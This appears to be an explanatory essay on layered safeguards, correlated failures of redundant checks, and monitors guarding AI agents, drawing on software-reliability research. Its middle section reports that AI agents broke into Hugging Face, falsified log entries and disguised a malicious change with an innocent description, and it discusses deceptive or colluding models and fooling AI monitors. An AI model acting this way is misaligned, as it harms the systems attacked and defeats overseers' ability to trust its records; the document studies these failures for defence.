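Matching weights is impractical and would reveal little, so a counterpart would have to compare something else, and evaluation software is a good candidate. Suppose Claude helped write a program that marks 10,000 saved answers as right or wrong. The developer could give the same specification to programmers who don't use Claude, or to another company's model, and ask for a second program. If fixed rules determine the marks, the two programs should agree on every answer. If they disagree on 50, a person can read all 50.

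This would need a specification precise enough that programs following it agree, saved answers that nobody has altered, and good reason to think that the second author doesn't share the first one's flaw. Agreement would then show that both programs probably follow the specification, but not that the evaluation contains the right questions, just as a match in Wheeler's test doesn't show that the source is harmless.

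The method works much less well when marking requires judgement, because honest graders disagree. Suppose two honest graders would disagree on about 500 of 10,000 answers. If one grader also changes 20 verdicts to favour its successor, the total rises to about 520, which is within the normal variation between sets of answers. Counting how many disagreements go each way would reveal a large bias but not this one, since a split of 270 to 250 could easily arise by chance.

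*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* notes that the models that evaluated Opus 4.8 came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It concludes that some of the system card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that the model is unsafe.

### An investigation that relied on a participant

Outside investigators faced this dependence in August 2026, when they examined how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They had more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

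Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If they averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need around 12 working days to read each one and about 65 years to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run the same model, and nearly all the rest had run an unreleased research model. The analysis used roughly $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, and produced well over a thousand pages.

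OpenAI supplied the records in stages:

| Visit | Transcripts available | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The investigators discovered the gap themselves. During the second visit, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and they could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI then repeated the analysis on a larger sample and invited the investigators back to see a fuller set. When they ran the test again, they identified the likely author of 99 messages out of 100.

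GPT-5.6 Sol did this tracing too, but the result is easier to rely on than its other work because a person can open the transcript at the cited place and check whether the message is there. But the sample was small, and one failure in 100 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 4.7%.

The terms of access limited what the investigators could learn. OpenAI set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, why, and how they worked together. The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems or question the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated.

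OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though not the general description of the scope and terms. The investigators kept the right to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without a note in the text, and they said it hadn't. METR took no payment, but Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, although they stand by their conclusions.

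The investigators' main caveats are about the analysis agents. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had attached an innocent description to a malicious change, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review the case, it made the account less accurate by suggesting that the first might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was.

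At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained entries that agents had falsified. All the falsified entries the investigators found were small and obvious tests. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that nobody had altered its logs, because an unaltered log can contain entries that were false when written. An early search for deception by GPT-5.6 Sol had missed these entries, and the later search could have missed subtler ones.

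The investigators found no specific sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had. Cotra told Axios that they didn't believe it had deceived them but had no way to confirm it (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*).

Critics said that the team was too small and the scope too narrow, especially because the agents' misbehaviour had begun before the agreed period and continued after it. Some argued that a report is not independent if its subject can redact it and decide whether to invite its authors back. Others objected that the method would fail if models really were covering for one another, which is when it would matter most.

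Defenders replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data, and that a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone. The investigators say they couldn't have done similar work in the time available without AI. These replies justify using AI for the analysis, but not relying so heavily on one model. A model from another developer could have searched a sample of the same transcripts, and people could have read the passages where the two models disagreed. It is unclear from the published report whether OpenAI would have allowed this. This check would have been a weaker test than Wheeler's, since the other model might also have tended to excuse the agents, but it could have caught errors specific to GPT-5.6 Sol.

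## When a second layer adds assurance and when it repeats the first

An added layer helps only where it catches something the existing layers missed. For example, a second model reading the same transcripts would have helped OpenAI's outside investigators only where it noticed something that GPT-5.6 Sol had not.

The general case for adding layers is strong. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends defence in depth for advanced AI, which is already common in nuclear safety and computer security. The US nuclear regulator defines it as several independent and redundant layers, so that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". It suits complex systems that face hard-to-predict events and can do serious damage when they fail, because nobody has to build a perfect safeguard or guess which one will fail.

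Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one safeguard that fails 1% of the time with ten that each fail 10% of the time. If the ten fail independently, they all fail together one time in ten billion. If they all fail in the same conditions, they fail together 10% of the time, so nine of them add nothing.

One real accident lies between these extremes. In January 1961 a US bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. Ee and colleagues recount that the fall disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, the aircraft's break-up disabled two more, and a single low-voltage switch prevented the explosion. Each mechanism may have been reliable on an ordinary flight, but the same crash defeated three of them.

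### The chance that both layers miss

Suppose two monitors examine every invoice. For each fraudulent one, let A be 1 if the first monitor misses it and 0 if it doesn't, and define B in the same way for the second. The product A × B is 1 only when both miss, so the joint miss rate is the average of that product. By the definition of covariance,

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses) + Cov(A, B).

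The covariance is positive if the monitors tend to miss the same invoices, zero if their misses are independent, and negative if they tend to miss different ones. It equals the correlation ρ multiplied by a term that depends on the two miss rates, *a* and *b*:

Cov(A, B) = ρ × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b)).

If two monitors each miss 5% of frauds and their misses are independent, 0.25% of frauds get past both. If the misses have a correlation of 0.3, the covariance adds 0.3 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 1.4 percentage points, so about 1.7% get past both, nearly seven times as many. The second monitor is still worth having because it catches two thirds of the frauds the first one misses, but a company that assumed independence would expect it to catch 95% of them.

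It may seem odd that monitors built by separate teams should be correlated at all. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this happens with programs. They gave each input *x* a difficulty θ(*x*), the proportion of all the programs that teams might write which would fail on it. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

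P(both fail) = (average θ)² + variance of θ.

A variance can't be negative, so separately written programs will, on average, fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The same thing can happen with invoices. Suppose 90% of forgeries are easy and each monitor misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each monitor misses 41%. Each monitor then misses 5% overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, both monitors miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41², or 1.69%, of all forgeries, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. The correlation arises because some forgeries are harder to spot, even though the teams didn't copy each other.

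Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the model to programs built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between the two functions, which can be negative, replaces the variance. Suppose half of all forgeries have a wrong account and the other half have a wrong amount. One monitor misses 1% of the first kind and 9% of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each misses 5% overall, but together they miss only 0.09%, compared with 0.25% if their misses were independent. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a negative covariance as possible but unlikely, and Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case.

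### A floor that more layers can't lower

Adding more monitors eventually solves the problem of hard invoices, because every new monitor has some chance of catching them. It can't solve the problem of a cause that defeats every monitor at once. If a wrong entry in the supplier file makes all of them miss a proportion *c* of frauds, and each independently misses a proportion *q* of the rest, then

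P(all *n* miss) = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *q*ⁿ.

As *n* grows, the second term disappears and *c* remains. In the table, each monitor alone misses 5% of frauds, and any monitor can block a payment:

| Monitors | Independent misses | A tenth of frauds are hard | All monitors miss the same 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 1.69% | 1.16% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 0.69% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.12% | 1.00% |
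| 10 | Practically 0 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

With two monitors, the last column looks better than the one before it, and its correlation is lower, at 0.19 instead of 0.30. With three or more monitors, the last column is worse. A company therefore can't use a correlation measured on pairs to predict how a larger stack would perform. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that one coefficient could describe how programs fail together.

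With majority voting, adding more programs can't remove failures on inputs that more than half of the possible programs get wrong. On an input that 60% of programs get wrong, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time, so voting does worse than a single program. In one of the published examples, seven programs did better than any larger number. The distributions of difficulty in these examples were invented, because hardly anyone had measured real ones.

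### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification, all the programs run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers in the 1980s hoped this would make software very reliable. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

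Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran it on a million random inputs and compared its output with that of a 28th program, which had already been tested several million times.

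Of the students' 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the million inputs, and six of those never failed. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds. Others overlooked one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. In the preliminary analysis, all the shared faults involved programs from both universities, so common teaching is not an obvious explanation.

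Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several former students objected that the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment was small, the programmers were students and the development process was casual. *Software Fault Tolerance* (Avizienis, 1990) describes a method that includes rules to isolate the teams and requirements that push them towards different designs. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had followed the method as its advocates had published it. They added that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates had been reported.

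The critics also said they had found very few identical faults in their own programs. Knight and Leveson replied that this was the wrong thing to count, because two programs can fail on the same input through different faults. They added that none of the rival experiments had tested whether programs fail independently, and that a later NASA-led experiment, with 20 programs from four universities, had tested this and also rejected independence.

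Knight and Leveson had the stronger case, but their result doesn't show that extra versions are useless. Single programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while majority votes of three programs failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%. Knight and Leveson also limited their conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

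Airbus used separately written software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, found no reports of catastrophic failures caused by software design faults in several safety-critical systems built this way. But they found too little public data to tell whether the same effort would have achieved more if used differently.

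Cost was long the main obstacle to N-version programming. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and people are experimenting with them again, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But a company that asks one model to write its rule engine five times is drawing five programs from the same population, the situation Eckhardt and Lee analysed.

### How alike language models' errors are

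Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, where the questions had more options, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

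On these two leaderboards, pairs of models agreed more often if they came from the same company or were known to share an architecture. But pairs of more accurate models also agreed more often, even when different companies had made them. One Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both missed, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

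These percentages measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula for two monitors. A monitor that can only approve or block has only one possible wrong answer in each case, so two such monitors always agree when both are wrong.

The same paper includes a simulation that is closer to a stack of checks. Twenty firms each rank job applicants with a language model picked at random and interview the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interviews. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Some were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible method would reject, so shared error explains only part of the gap.

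Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of agreement between models that adjusts for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If this actually happens on 91% of questions, they are halfway from chance to perfect agreement, and a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. For two monitors with equal error rates that only approve or block, this number equals ρ. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

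The researchers then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because the similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. But on the multiple-choice version, the Llama model had scored 51% and the Qwen model 41%.

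Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best ones, so we can't tell from them whether the trend has continued. They do give the furniture buyer a good reason not to treat "made by another company" as proof of independence.

### Alignment techniques with common weaknesses

Developers also stack methods for training a model to behave as intended. Dung and Mai compared seven of these with seven conditions that might defeat them:

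- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to pay for safety.
- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models learn early on to pretend to share their developers' aims.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate against the people overseeing them.
- **Spillover:** training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely.
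- **Evaluation:** judging work is hardly easier than doing it.
- **Generalisation:** good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

| Technique | Conditions that could defeat it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback: people rate a model's answers | Capability, deception, spillover, evaluation, generalisation | |
| AI feedback: a model rates answers by written principles | The same five, and collusion | |
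| Weak-to-strong training: a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion | |
| Debate: two models argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, spillover, evaluation, generalisation | Cost |
| Representation engineering: developers alter the internal signals behind a behaviour | Deception, generalisation | |
| Scientist AI: a system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost | Capability, collusion |
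| Iterated amplification: a person splits tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, generalisation | |

The first three techniques are the easiest to add to current training, but they share five weaknesses. A developer who used all three would have three layers of protection against a careless rater but perhaps only one against a deceptive model. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair because the only weakness they clearly share is generalisation. However, nobody had yet shown that debate works in a highly capable general system.

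Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. Their verdicts are judgements rather than measurements, and some are debatable. For example, they count deception and collusion as possible problems for iterated amplification in their discussion, but mark it as free of both in their table. Identifying a shared weakness also doesn't establish how likely the condition behind it is, so the comparison can suggest possible sources of covariance but can't quantify it.

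### Different judges and different evidence

The furniture buyer could give the same invoice to three excellent monitor models from three companies. If the invoice is a perfect forgery, all three may approve it, however differently they reason, so having three models read one document provides little more assurance than having one read it.

*Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested this with simulated supplier payments. It used twelve monitors, pairing each of four small language models from different families with each of three records: the invoice email, the company's own supplier record and the supplier's web portal. Each monitor checked every payment against its one record. Zanolini then tried to mislead the monitors into approving frauds and into blocking correct payments.

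Monitors reliably approved a fraud together only when they had all read the same record. Monitors of the same family that read a different record still objected. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon showed the same pattern in a later test, though Zanolini had not fixed the predictions in advance. Small models from several families, however, could wrongly block together whichever record they read, while the three larger models almost never did.

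This suggests counting records instead of votes. Under Zanolini's rule, a payment goes through if the monitors that approve it have read at least two different records. On new data, the rule blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% and was no safer. Four monitors read each record, so a company that only counts votes needs five approvals to be sure that two records support the payment. A company that counts records may need only two approvals, so a few wrong objections are much less likely to block a correct payment.

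Zanolini states a condition that limits the rule. Let *F* be any set of monitors that someone can mislead into approving a fraud, and *G* any set that someone can mislead into blocking a good payment. A rule can always avoid both mistakes only if no *F* and *G* together include every monitor. Suppose every monitor except the invoice's readers wrongly blocks a good payment. The company then sees approvals only from the invoice's readers, just as it would if the invoice were forged, so no rule can tell the two cases apart.

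The twelve language models failed this test in one of the cases that Zanolini measured. Adding a conventional rule engine, which compares fields and can't be swayed by persuasive text, restored the test's condition in all the measured cases. A second layer can therefore be valuable because it is much simpler than the first.

Zanolini studied payments that had a factually right answer, so the results don't show how to combine opinions about whether the company needs 60 new chairs. The records must also be independent, and they aren't if a clerk copied the account number from the invoice into the supplier file.

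### When an adversary chooses the case

An average miss rate is reliable only if nobody picks the cases with the monitors in mind. Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, and Knight and Leveson generated theirs at random. A fraudster, however, has good reason to look for invoices that all the monitors miss.

In the example where a tenth of forgeries are hard, two monitors together miss 1.69% of all forgeries but 16.8% of the hard ones. A fraudster who learns to send only hard ones succeeds about ten times as often, although neither monitor has changed. If the company measured the correlation between the monitors' misses on these invoices alone, it would find zero, because the misses are independent within the group, yet both monitors would still miss the same one in six hard forgeries. In the example with a shared cause, a fraudster who knows which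 supplier entry is wrong succeeds every time.

The objection is correct. The average joint miss rate is the right figure for honest mistakes, such as a supplier's typing error, but against an adversary the company needs the joint miss rate for the worst kind of case the adversary can produce. Monitors with opposite strengths also do well by this standard. If one is good at accounts and the other at amounts, as in the example of negative covariance, 0.09% of forgeries get past both, whichever kind the fraudster sends.

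A defender can reply that blind spots are hard to find and that failed attempts may raise an alarm. Keeping the choice of monitors secret may also help, as it does with Wheeler's second compiler, but secrecy protects less if the monitors are models that anyone can use. The company can't prove by testing that no shared blind spot exists because, as Zanolini acknowledges, a result of zero covers only the attempts that somebody made.

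### What another layer costs

The most visible drawback of a second layer is more false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 payments are fraudulent, and a monitor misses 5% of frauds and wrongly blocks 2% of good payments. On average it stops 9.5 frauds and about 200 good payments. The company then adds a second monitor with the same error rates. If the two monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.3 and their false alarms are independent, together they stop 9.83 frauds and about 396 good payments, or roughly 590 extra false alarms for each extra fraud caught.

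If the company blocked a payment only when both monitors flagged it, false alarms would fall to about four, but the share of frauds that get through would rise to 8.3%, which is worse than with one monitor. Sending every alarm to the approver would avoid both problems in theory, but it would add to the volume of requests that already makes people review less carefully.

A new layer also adds components that can fail. The second monitor needs access to invoices and correspondence, so they could leak from one more place, and it needs the power to stop payments. A program, called a voter, must also combine the monitors' verdicts. Eckhardt and Lee assumed a perfect voter, but if a real one wrongly passes 0.5% of frauds, it lets through twice as many as two independent monitors would both miss. Littlewood and colleagues warn that complex redundant structures bring new forms of unreliability.

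Keeping layers independent can weaken other safeguards. Boeing decided against separately written versions of the software for its 777 because that would have restricted communication between software engineers and system engineers. This communication is an important defence against mistakes in the requirements, which every version would otherwise inherit.

People may also put less work into each layer because they expect the others to catch its mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming proposed this as a saving. In their 1986 paper, Knight and Leveson quote Avizienis suggesting that developers could combine versions that had skipped the usual checks and still get a highly reliable system. They also mention a published proposal to get software by mail order from hobbyist programmers.

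The approver may relax in the same way, as Shapiro's account of guardians would predict. Suppose an approver working alone misses 20% of frauds, but misses 60% after the company installs a monitor, because the monitor's approval reassures them. If the monitor misses 5% of frauds and the approver is equally likely to miss any fraud, 3% get past both, and the company is still much safer than before. If the monitor misses 40%, 24% get past both, and the company would have been better off without it. Tests of the approver done before the monitor was installed wouldn't reveal this, so the company has to plant its false invoices again, this time letting the approver see the monitor's verdict.

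## When a simple check guards a complex system

The conventional rule engine in Zanolini's experiments was useful because it was much simpler than the language models and worked differently. Simplicity also helps because engineers can sometimes calculate how much protection a simple check adds without knowing how its failures correlate with those of the system it guards.

### A check that may have no faults

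The idea grew out of work on the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. As Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, the main system has about 100,000 lines of software, so nobody thought they could plausibly claim it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail on up to one in 1,000 of the occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly argue that its design has no faults.

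Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect". A perfect backup, in their sense, never fails in the way that matters for safety, however long it runs, though it may fall short of some minor requirement. Nobody can be certain that a backup is perfect, so assessors estimate the probability that it isn't.

The furniture buyer can use the same reasoning for payments to unvetted accounts. Let channel A be the agent and the monitor model together, which fail if they let such a payment through. Channel B is the rule engine, which compares the account number with the supplier file. Leaving aside mistakes in the file for now, there are four cases:

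| Agent and monitor | Rule engine | Can the bad payment go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Work on this invoice | Has no fault | No |
| Work on this invoice | Has a fault | No |
| Fail on this invoice | Has no fault | No |
| Fail on this invoice | Has a fault | Perhaps |

Only the last case matters, so

P(bad payment) = P(A fails and B has a fault) × P(B misses it, given that A fails and B has a fault).

Nobody knows the second factor, because it depends on what the fault is. Littlewood and Rushby set it to 1, the worst possible value, which means they assume that a faulty rule engine misses every bad payment that gets past the agent and the monitor.

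The first factor is easier to handle. The rule engine either has a fault or doesn't, and this doesn't change from one invoice to the next. If we already know how often A fails, learning that B has a fault doesn't alter the chance that A will fail on the next invoice. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(bad payment) ≤ p_A × p_B,

where p_A is the probability that A fails on a random invoice and p_B is the probability that B has any relevant fault. If p_A is 1 in 1,000 and p_B is 1 in 100, the chance of a bad payment is at most 1 in 100,000.

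With two fallible monitors, the calculation needed a covariance term because a hard invoice can cause both to fail. A hard invoice can also make the agent more likely to fail, but it can't put a fault into the rule engine. A faulty engine might well miss exactly the invoices that the agent gets wrong, but the formula already covers the worst case, in which the engine misses all of them.

A program either has a fault or doesn't, so to give that a probability, Littlewood and Rushby suggest imagining all the programs that similar teams might have written for the same task with the same methods. The probability, p_B, is the share of those programs with a fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, compare the calculation to drawing a ball from each of two urns, one of demands and one of programs, where neither draw affects the other.

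The two numbers need different evidence. Testers can estimate p_A by running many realistic cases, which Littlewood and Rushby consider feasible down to about 1 in 10,000. The evidence for a low p_B comes mainly from the program's simplicity, a precise specification, and a proof that the program meets it. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience estimating such a number. If a final test reveals even one failure, the program can no longer be claimed to be perfect, and they would replace the whole channel.

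### When the first channel always fails

The figure of 1 in 1,000 applies to ordinary invoices. If a fraudster learns to write invoices that the agent and monitor always accept, p_A rises to 1 and the bound becomes p_B, or 1 in 100.

That is a thousand times worse than before, but still better than a monitor that misses 1% of frauds. Such a monitor will probably let through at least one of 300 independent attempts. There is at least a 99% chance that the rule engine stops every attempt, whether there are 300 or 3,000, because an engine without faults never lets one through. Zhao and colleagues make the general point that a system's chance of running without failure for any length of time is at least its probability of being perfect.

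If the company's engine does have a fault, a fraudster who finds it may be able to exploit it every time. The company should therefore still limit how much money can leave in a week.

To give this protection, the engine has to be correct for every possible input, including inputs that no honest supplier would send. Zhao and colleagues later studied a weaker property, "quasi-perfection". A channel is quasi-perfect if its failure rate is so low that it will probably never fail during its lifetime. In their example, a reactor has about two demands a year for 50 years. A channel that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 99% chance of handling all 100. Quasi-perfection is easier to support with tests than perfection, because a nearly perfect channel can pass a long run of tests without failing, just as a perfect one would.

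A channel is quasi-perfect if its chance of failing on a randomly selected demand is practically zero. Suppose the rule engine fails only when an account number contains one unusual character. Its failure rate is practically zero until a fraudster discovers that character. Quasi-perfection therefore protects well against accidents but much less well against an adversary.

### Shared causes and linked doubts

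The supplier file, which the calculation left aside, can defeat both channels. To allow for such causes, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability *C* that something makes both channels fail:

P(bad payment) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value of *C* for a well-designed safety system. British assessors often apply similar limits, refusing to credit any system with a failure probability below about 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. With the earlier figures, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Reducing each channel's failure probability to 1 in 10,000 would reduce their product to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000 because *C* would not change.

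A furniture company probably can't justify such a low value. If one in 2,000 payments relies on a wrong entry in the supplier file, *C* is 50 times the product of 1 in 100,000. The company would then gain more from checking the file than from perfecting the rule engine.

The assessor's doubts about the two channels may also be linked. Suppose the assessor thinks the project is equally likely to have been careful or careless. In a careful project, p_A would be 0.0002 and p_B 0.002. In a careless one, they would be 0.0018 and 0.018. The averages are still 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, but the average of the products is 1.64 in 100,000, not 1 in 100,000. The extra 0.64 in 100,000 is again a covariance, but between the assessor's beliefs about the channels rather than between the channels' failures.

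Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, calculated how bad this could be if the assessor can't say how the doubts are linked. In one example, the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 1 in 100,000 and 95% confident that p_B is below 1 in 100. The safe bound on the probability of failure is about 5%, because both 5% doubts might apply in the same situation, and the first channel could then always fail while the second is faulty. That bound is 500,000 times the 1 in 10 million obtained by multiplying the two limits.

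Few assessors are that pessimistic. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is no worse than 1 in 1,000 and p_B no worse than 1 in 10, the bound falls to about 1 in 100,000. Ruling out the worst possibilities can therefore help more than gaining confidence in an ambitious figure.

Against a capable adversary, the company can't rule out that p_A is 1. But if it assumes that p_A is 1, the link between its doubts about p_A and p_B no longer matters, because a fixed number can't vary with p_B. The company then needs only its average estimate of p_B, plus an allowance for shared causes such as the supplier file.

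### Checks that act when they shouldn't

A rule engine that blocks every payment guarantees that the company never pays a stranger, but it also stops the company from paying its suppliers.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore estimate two probabilities for a check: that it has a flaw that could stop it acting when it should, and that it has one that could make it act when it shouldn't. They weight each kind of failure by the harm it would do. They suggest that the second probability may have to be as low as 1 in a million if a false alarm could be very harmful, but can be much higher if it would only be inconvenient. For the furniture buyer, a wrongly blocked invoice might take €50 of staff time, so 360 of them would cost as much as one fraudulent payment of €18,000.

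False alarms can be far more serious in an aircraft. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. Monitoring software treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data, but the aircraft really was rolling that fast. The software triggered an automatic reset, and the main instrument displays went blank for a while. The monitor had followed its specification, so proving the software correct would not have prevented the blackout.

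Trying to avoid false alarms can also disable a check. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The two main fuel computers had faults, and the one in charge couldn't send its commands to the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and produced a low-level warning, but the aircraft's warning system discarded it unless both main computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to avoid false alarms. The condition made the independent warning depend on the health reports of the system it was supposed to check.

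They would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, since a bad distribution would show up early in the flight and checking for it would seldom raise a false alarm. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety argument for the whole system, because a component's own requirements may contain the mistake that the monitor needs to catch.

### Guarding AI and assuring AI

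Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, contrast two ways to make a system safe when it contains AI. One is to guard the AI with simpler systems that limit what it can do, so that safety depends on the AI as little as possible. The other is to gather evidence that the AI itself behaves well. They prefer guards because traditional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of every critical component, which they consider infeasible for systems that learn from data.

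*AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), a later position paper, argues that attention has shifted in the wrong direction, from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

The main obstacle to relying on guards alone is perception. A guard for a self-driving car could enforce a simple rule about braking distance. At 30 metres per second, a car that slows by 6 metres per second every second needs 30²/(2 × 6), or 75 metres, to stop. A short program can do this calculation perfectly, but it also needs the distance to the next car. If a learned model estimates that distance from a camera image, the guard depends on AI too. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that developers can't assure that such a model's picture of the world is accurate.

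Designers of cars and robots therefore often need both approaches. They can guard the driving decisions with conventional rules, but they also need evidence about the perception those rules rely on. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a guard to use AI if simpler guards protect it in turn and the last guards are conventional.

A worked example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because they need more assurance than the sensor and learned parts might make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify. Their logic can therefore be checked, but the guards still can't respond to anything the sensor fails to detect.

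The furniture buyer's rule engine mostly avoids the problem because it receives account numbers and orders as database records. If the company wanted the engine to refuse payment for cracked chairs, a model might have to find the cracks in warehouse photographs. The rule "don't pay if there are cracks" would still be simple, but the model would get some photographs wrong, so the check as a whole could no longer be perfect. To predict how well the check and the agent worked together, the company would again need to know how their errors were correlated.

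### Why checking can be cheaper than producing

A small checker can sometimes guard a much more complex system because checking an answer may take far less work than finding it. Suppose the furniture buyer's bank statement shows a single transfer of €63,412.50 that covered some of 40 invoices from one supplier. There are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of invoices. Finding one with the right total could take a long time, but checking a proposed combination takes only addition. The company can accept a proposal from anyone, including an unreliable language model, because it can check the total itself.

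In the 1990s, the computer scientist George Necula applied this idea to programs from untrusted authors, in a method called proof-carrying code. It works as follows:

1. The person who will run the program publishes a safety policy, for example that the program may read only its own area of memory.
2. The author writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The recipient's software examines the program and works out a logical statement that must be true if the program is to obey the policy.
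4. A small checker confirms that the supplied proof really proves that statement.

The recipient doesn't need to know who the author is or how they found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the statement in step 3 usually changes and the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy.

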